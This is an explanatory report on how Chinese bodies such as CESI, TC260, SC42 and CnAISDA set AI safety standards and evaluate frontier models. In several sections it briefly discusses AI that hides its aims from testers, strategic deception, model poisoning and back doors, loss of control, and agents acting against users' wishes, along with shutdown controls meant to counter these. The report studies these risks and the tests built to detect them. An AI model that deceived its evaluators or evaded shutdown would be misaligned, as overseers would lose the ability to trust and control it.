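CAC's influence is clearest in who wrote the framework. CNCERT, China's computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting of version 2.0 under CAC's guidance, according to CAC's announcement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer describe CNCERT as another CAC body. They also note that the acknowledgements include Alibaba, Huawei, universities and research laboratories, so CAC led a broad effort.

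Xinhuanet names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which is linked to CAC, and CAC's data and technology centre as the drafters of version 3.0 of the framework, released on 14 September 2026. Neither announcement mentions CESI. CESI may have contributed, but CAC appears to give the framework to its own institutes while CESI leads on more practical guides.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers agents much more extensively than earlier versions, with an appendix on managing their risks. It also includes a principle on preventing loss of control, which wasn't among the four principles of version 1.0. In the preface, TC260 calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself recursively, because the technology's speed and direction could exceed what humans can foresee and control.

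Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the emphasis on agents in an interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said regulators used to deal with real-world conduct and information that had moved online, but an agent's online actions can now affect the physical world. Although the framework isn't mandatory, Wen described it as a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies.

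The framework gains force when TC260 turns parts of it into standards. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading AI risks. By spring 2026, WG9 had a draft for comment on grading the security of AI applications. Sheehan and Singer expect this process to move faster in China than in the United States, where the standards agency NIST has a similar voluntary framework, so they read the Chinese framework mainly as a plan for domestic regulators and companies, although TC260 also publishes it in English.

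Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safeguards, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and inspections by regulators. Demand for third-party checks could bring work to CESI's testing business even where CAC's institutes write the framework.

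### SC42 assesses the company

SC42's main safety standard, GB/T 46347-2025, published in October 2025, assesses how well an organisation manages AI risks rather than setting a pass mark for a chatbot's answers. SESEC lists six areas of capability: planning, communication, assessment, treatment, monitoring and review. Assessors score the organisation and place it on a scale from an initial to an optimisation level.

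A company might score well because it has named people responsible for AI risks, keeps records and reviews incidents. The score helps customers choose a supplier, but a well-organised company can still release a dangerous model.

GB/T 46347 draws on three sources. The first two are Chinese: the general standard for risk management, which is identical to ISO 31000, and TC260's safety framework, so SC42 is building on the other committee's work. The third is ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, which European standards bodies have also adopted. SESEC stresses that GB/T 46347 is neither an adoption nor a modified version of ISO/IEC 23894, because SC42 devised its own assessment model. A European company could reuse some of its existing procedures but would still need a separate Chinese assessment.

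The standard probably grew out of T/CESA 1193-2022, an association standard that CESA published under nearly the same title, "Information Technology - Artificial Intelligence - Risk Management Capability Assessment". SESEC doesn't list it among the sources, so the evidence for the link is the title and subject.

CESI has announced pilot assessments in software, internet services, finance and the defence industry. SESEC expects large Chinese customers to start asking suppliers for these assessments, which could make the standard a practical condition for doing business. That is plausible, but the pilots alone don't show that buyers will insist on the assessments.

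In spring 2026 TC260's WG9 discussed a similar draft standard, a method for assessing the maturity of organisations' AI security capabilities. Companies may end up having to provide much of the same evidence for both standards. CESI has less to lose from this rivalry than from its rivalry with CAICT, because it is the secretariat of both committees.

### Has SC42 caught up on advanced AI?

IAPS judged in October 2024 that TC260 was a promising Chinese counterpart for the American and British AI safety institutes. It thought SC42 might become one but had not yet done enough comparable work. SC42 has done more since then, including GB/T 46347. In December 2025, its trustworthiness group also discussed a proposed national standard on managing the risks of generative AI.

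The proposal has an international counterpart, ISO/IEC TS 25568, on addressing risks in generative AI systems. China leads its development, and experts from Alibaba Cloud were working on both texts. They borrowed the structure of the international document but planned to change the technical content substantially to suit China. SESEC reported strong support in the group, and many experts wanted China to publish its own version before the international one was finished. Publishing first would help China set its own domestic requirements, but it would weaken the case for a shared international standard if the two versions differ.

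In November 2026 SAMR said that China had worked with several countries on a guideline for generative AI risks, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The guideline is very likely TS 25568. SAMR called it the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI and gave deepfakes and model "poisoning" as examples of the risks.

These examples show why IAPS's ranking still holds. SC42 now does substantial work on AI risks, but mostly on familiar ones. The main risk sources SESEC lists for GB/T 46347 are discrimination, biased data, privacy violations, deepfakes and "information cocoons", where people see only what they already like. In a partial exception, Chinese experts from SC42 led work on ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 international specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. TC260 has gone further into agents,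 weapons and loss of control, but its lead is smaller than it looks because most of this material is in a voluntary framework.

### What a chatbot company has to do

Suppose a company wants to offer a general-purpose chatbot to the Chinese public in December 2026. These are the main documents it would meet:

| Document | Main body behind it | Does the company have to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 generative AI rules | CAC | Yes |
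| Generative AI security requirements, GB/T 45654-2025 | TC260 | Voluntary on paper; needed in practice for CAC's assessment |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | CAC and TC260 | Yes |
| Interim measures on human-like AI services | CAC | Yes, if the chatbot acts as a companion or similar persona |
| Mandatory standard for AI agents | CAC and TC260 | Not yet; relevant later if the chatbot can operate tools |
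| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, guided by CAC | No, but regulators may use it as a yardstick |
| Risk management assessment, GB/T 46347-2025 | SC42 | No, unless a customer asks for it |
| Large-model series, GB/T 45288 | SC42 | No |

The company should start with the security assessment, because CAC can keep the service off the market. It would test the model against TC260's requirements, fix any failures and file its report. It would also need to label the chatbot's output.

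The next steps depend on the product's design. A chatbot that answers questions about train times raises few issues under the measures on human-like services, which took effect in mid-July 2026, as *网信产业动态周报* reported. The measures matter a great deal if the company gives the chatbot a personality and encourages users to confide in it. If the chatbot can also book the train, it would be an agent, and the company would be wise to build in permission checks and a shutdown control before the mandatory standard arrives.

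CESI's risk management assessment can wait until after launch. It may help the company win contracts with banks or large state-owned firms, but a good score wouldn't replace CAC's review.

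## What part does CESI play in work on the risks of advanced AI?

CESI's part is small and mostly indirect. It isn't among the founders of CnAISDA, the network that represents China in exchanges about AI safety. Other institutions do the best-known Chinese testing for catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people build weapons or escapes human control. But CESI has written standards for large models with several of the network's founders, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

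### How CnAISDA began

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes how a group of well-connected Chinese experts then pushed for a counterpart. In June 2024 several Chinese panellists at a conference in Beijing welcomed the idea. The next month the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions and websites that looked like bids to become China's counterpart.

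In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting, and China wasn't a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) attributes this at least partly to the lack of a Chinese institute. CnAISDA made its debut three months later, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its eight founders are:

- **Universities:** Tsinghua University and Peking University.
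- **Research institutions:** the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **MIIT institutes:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

In July 2026, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, still listed the same eight names.

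CnAISDA's main purpose is to speak for China abroad. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, researchers or budget of its own, according to Singer and colleagues, and its address and phone number were at Tsinghua. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission has publicly confirmed that the Chinese government backs CnAISDA, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article based on the Carnegie paper.

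At the launch, CnAISDA proposed scientific agreement on "red lines" and early warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human survival. It also encouraged standards organisations to work together. CESI has long experience of that kind of work but is not on the list.

### Who is in the network, and who isn't

Neither the Carnegie paper nor DigiChina's article discusses CESI's absence. Singer and colleagues write that China built a network so that the government could bring in several strong institutions without choosing a winner. That doesn't explain why these eight institutions became the founders.

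Belonging to MIIT didn't rule an institute out, since CAICT and CCID both belong to it. CCID is the odder choice, because it advises the government on industry and supports trade associations, and had done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support, or may represent industrial development in a group that would otherwise lean towards safety, but they make clear that both explanations are guesses.

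DigiChina pointed out that the list of founders, which doesn't include CESI, also left out the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a similar body in Shanghai, although both have AI safety in their names. The Beijing institute's director, Zeng Yi, is nevertheless one of the experts on CnAISDA's website, through the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so an institution can be close to the network without being a founder.

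An earlier comparison by IAPS anticipated much of the membership. In October 2024, before CnAISDA existed, IAPS looked for Chinese institutions that did the same work as the British and American institutes. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended five:

| Institution | Research and evaluations | Standards | International cooperation | Later a founder of CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
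| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BAAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TC260 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | No | No | Yes | Yes, through the university |

IAPS mentioned CESI as a developer of standards but didn't assess CESI itself as a counterpart. It left CESI's committee SC42 off its list of counterparts because SC42 had concentrated on general AI development and applications. The comparison slightly understated CESI's role, since CESI runs the secretariat of TC260, which IAPS did list.

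### Testing for dangerous behaviour

CAICT was early to test models for safety. In early 2024, it put 7,343 questions to eight models for its AI Safety Benchmark. The benchmark is part of Fangsheng, CAICT's testing platform, whose safety tests cover gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT also checks whether a model's answers contain "appeals for rights" or "anti-human inclinations", which IAPS thought might reflect concern about losing control of AI.

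This is weak evidence about loss of control. A harmless model might ask for rights because it was trained on a lot of science fiction, and a model hiding its aims would have no reason to mention them. IAPS also thought that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because a good score helps sell their products. CESI's LMBench gives companies a similar incentive.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further. This government-backed institution trains its own models, including the InternLM family, and runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform. In 2024 its researchers published SALAD-Bench, which tests, among other things, whether a model will manipulate people or help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

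In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which describes how developers of the most capable general-purpose systems should monitor and manage severe risks. They then used it to assess Chinese and foreign models, partly with Inspect, the British institute's testing software. AI Frontiers described this as a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on strategic deception or the spread of weapons knowledge, but said such work was still much less developed in China than in the United States and Britain.

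Paul Triolo argues that the laboratory has the skills of a national evaluator but not the powers, in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of observations from the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. He found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its results automatically affect regulators' decisions. It also competes with the companies whose models it might test. CAC does have power over releases, but its required tests concentrate on other risks.

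CESI has plenty of experience testing large models, but it doesn't appear to have published comparable work on deception, weapons or loss of control. The gap matters because a standards committee needs a working test before it can tell companies to use it.

### Company promises

Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through CAICT and CnAISDA. These were modeled on the commitments AI developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks and define the level of risk at which they would act. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed them around the time of the Paris summit.

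In December 2024, AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT runs, released a Chinese version of the commitments with 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. At the July 2025 WAIC, companies restated these commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers reported that several important companies, most notably DeepSeek, were missing from the second round, but gave no reason for DeepSeek's absence.

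In 2025 AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy worldwide. A formal standard could help by giving customers and regulators something specific to check. Singer and colleagues asked whether CAICT and AIIA could use the commitments to bring Chinese and international standards closer together, but left the question open. Neither account of the commitments mentions CESI.

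### Tsinghua's diplomacy

Tsinghua founded its Institute for AI International Governance in 2020. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, leads it, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is its honorary president. Both have warned publicly about extreme risks from AI. The institute studies policy and hosts discussions. Its 2023 international forum included a session on frontier AI safety, with participants from Anthropic and other Western organisations.

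Fu also leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that participants have discussed AI in the control of nuclear weapons and written a shared glossary of AI terms.

CESI's experts negotiate the wording of technical standards in ISO/IEC committees, where a project usually starts with an agreed scope. Fu and Xue's diplomatic work deals with questions whose scope hasn't been agreed yet, such as which AI capabilities should alarm every government. A glossary of AI terms is one of the few products that would be useful in both kinds of work.

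### The 2023 task force

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's clearest link with CESI began on 7 July 2023, when the General Group announced the leaders of a task force on large-model standards. The General Group is the coordinating body in which CESI has a leading role. *Large scale model testing standard set for China* (Wang, 2023) named the task force's head as the "Shanghai artificial intelligence innovation center". The six joint leaders were Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, 360, Huawei Cloud and China Mobile. The task force's first job was a national standard for testing large models.

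The "innovation center" is almost certainly the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chinese media reports of the same announcement, relayed by the Hong Kong brokerage uSMART, named the laboratory as leader alongside Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and other companies. The centre appears under its own name in the drafting lists of the standards that followed.

Like the big technology companies, the laboratory works with both of MIIT's institutes, CESI and CAICT. The day before the announcement, it and CAICT had launched a centre for testing large models, as Liao (2023) reported in *Baidu, Huawei, and Alibaba to Spearhead China's Effort*.

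SAMR and SAC published the first three parts of the resulting series, GB/T 45288, on 28 February 2025:

1. General requirements
2. Evaluation metrics and methods
3. Assessing the maturity of large-model services

TC28, whose secretariat is at CESI, proposed the series. It also planned two more parts, one on computer vision models and one on multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data.

The foreword to SAMR's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025) doesn't mention the task force. But its drafting list has CESI first and the innovation centre second, and includes all six companies that were joint leaders. Part 2 has the same subject and leaders as the task force, so it is very likely the standard the task force set out to write. CESI and the centre are also listed first and second in SAMR's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 1* (2025).

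Tsinghua is listed fifth among the drafters of Part 1 and sixth among those of Part 2. BAAI and the Institute of Automation also helped to draft Part 2. In all, half of CnAISDA's eight founders worked on CESI's main standard for testing large models. They were doing so less than a month after the network's launch, and presumably for many months before it. CAICT isn't listed as a drafter of Part 2, which fits the division between CESI and CAICT.

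### What GB/T 45288 measures

Part 2 mainly tests how useful a model is. It covers 46 types of task. Thirty of them, such as mathematical reasoning and spotting unusual events in a video, involve understanding text, images or sound. The other 16 involve producing something, such as a summary or computer code. Evaluators need at least 200 test items for each ability. They run the tests three times and average the results.

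For some tasks people score the answers from one to five. They give an overall score and then rate eight qualities:

- relevance
- completeness
- usefulness
- coherence
- consistency
- following instructions
- truthfulness
- harmfulness

Harmfulness covers prejudice, violence, discrimination, illegal content and anything contrary to China's "core socialist values". A model gets five points if it firmly refuses every potentially harmful request and gives no indirect help, and one point if it fails to refuse most of them.

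This score could catch some dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone make a weapon. But it measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, rather than what the model can do. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent would get full marks for refusing, even though someone might later find a way around the refusal. Frontier evaluators therefore also try to measure how much a model could help an attacker. Part 2 has no such test, and none for deception or for resisting human control.

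The series also covers many models that are not at the frontier. Part 1 defines a large model as one that generally has at least 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That threshold is very low by 2026 standards. It makes sense for a general industrial standard, but it would be a poor way to identify the few systems that might pose catastrophic risks.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory was on the standard's drafting list and had the relevant expertise, as its researchers published SALAD-Bench while the standard was in progress. Even so, the final text doesn't include that kind of test.

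### Two meetings in Shanghai

CESI and CnAISDA both held meetings about AI standards at the July 2026 WAIC, CESI's on 17 July and CnAISDA's the next day. CESI held its meeting with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, a separate organisation from the similarly named Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both Shanghai institutions are on the drafting list for Part 2 of GB/T 45288. CESI and the research institute also helped to organise the previous year's forum, according to SESEC's *CEN-CENELEC JTC21 Involved in 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC)*.

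Most of the work announced at CESI's forum was about making AI useful and reliable in industry, and the safety concerns it addressed were real but mostly familiar. SESEC reported that CESI, Huawei, Baidu and others released version 2.0 of QiuSuo, a set of benchmarks for computing power, large models, agents and embodied intelligence. They hope other countries will recognise its results. CESI also published a report on the ethics of AI agents with Alibaba and Peking University, which is a founder of CnAISDA. The planned guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence will cover functional safety, which means preventing a machine from causing harm when something goes wrong.

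More than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies, attended CnAISDA's closed discussion the next evening. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who heads Tsinghua's School of Artificial Intelligence, named three main risks of frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion". Speakers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented work on measuring capabilities and safety. The Tsinghua institute's account lists no speaker from CESI, though someone from CESI may have attended.

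Participants at both meetings wanted countries to recognise each other's standards or test results. CESI is better placed to get a text approved by ISO/IEC, while CnAISDA's members know more about what a frontier safety test should contain.

### Are frontier risks reaching formal standards?

China's standards bodies are beginning to work on the risks of advanced AI, mainly through TC260. The final version of TC260's generative AI standard, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), took effect in November 2025. Its three chapters of requirements cover training data, models and security measures. It has no separate chapter on the long-term risks that TC260 mentioned in its early guidance but left out of the first draft.

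The planned mandatory standard for AI agents is a better example because it covers human intervention and emergency shutdown. These controls would matter if an agent began to act against its user's wishes. They are also routine good practice for software that can spend money or delete files, so the standard doesn't show that regulators now share Yao's fears.

CESI may be involved more directly through the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Xu Jia, a researcher at the laboratory, presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model for AI at CnAISDA's July meeting. A few months earlier, TC260's AI security group, which the laboratory's director leads, had discussed a draft method for assessing the maturity of organisations' AI security. The similar subjects suggest a connection, but the two could be separate projects. If they are connected, CESI, as TC260's secretariat, would help bring the laboratory's work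 into a national standard.

Observers at the 2026 WAIC disagreed about how much demand there is for such standards. Triolo thought Chinese institutions had largely settled whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety bodies and were now dividing up the work. Triolo listed CAICT and TC260 as the standards bodies involved and didn't mention CESI. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the same collection, was more sceptical. Graylin's contacts described official "safety" mainly as control over information, and Chinese developers generally treated it as a compliance matter.

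The two accounts are compatible, since Triolo was mostly describing research institutions and Graylin was describing regulators and companies. Regulators and companies matter more for CESI, because ministries and companies propose most of the projects its committees take on. A good test from Shanghai or Tsinghua will probably remain a research paper until a ministry or company wants it as a standard.
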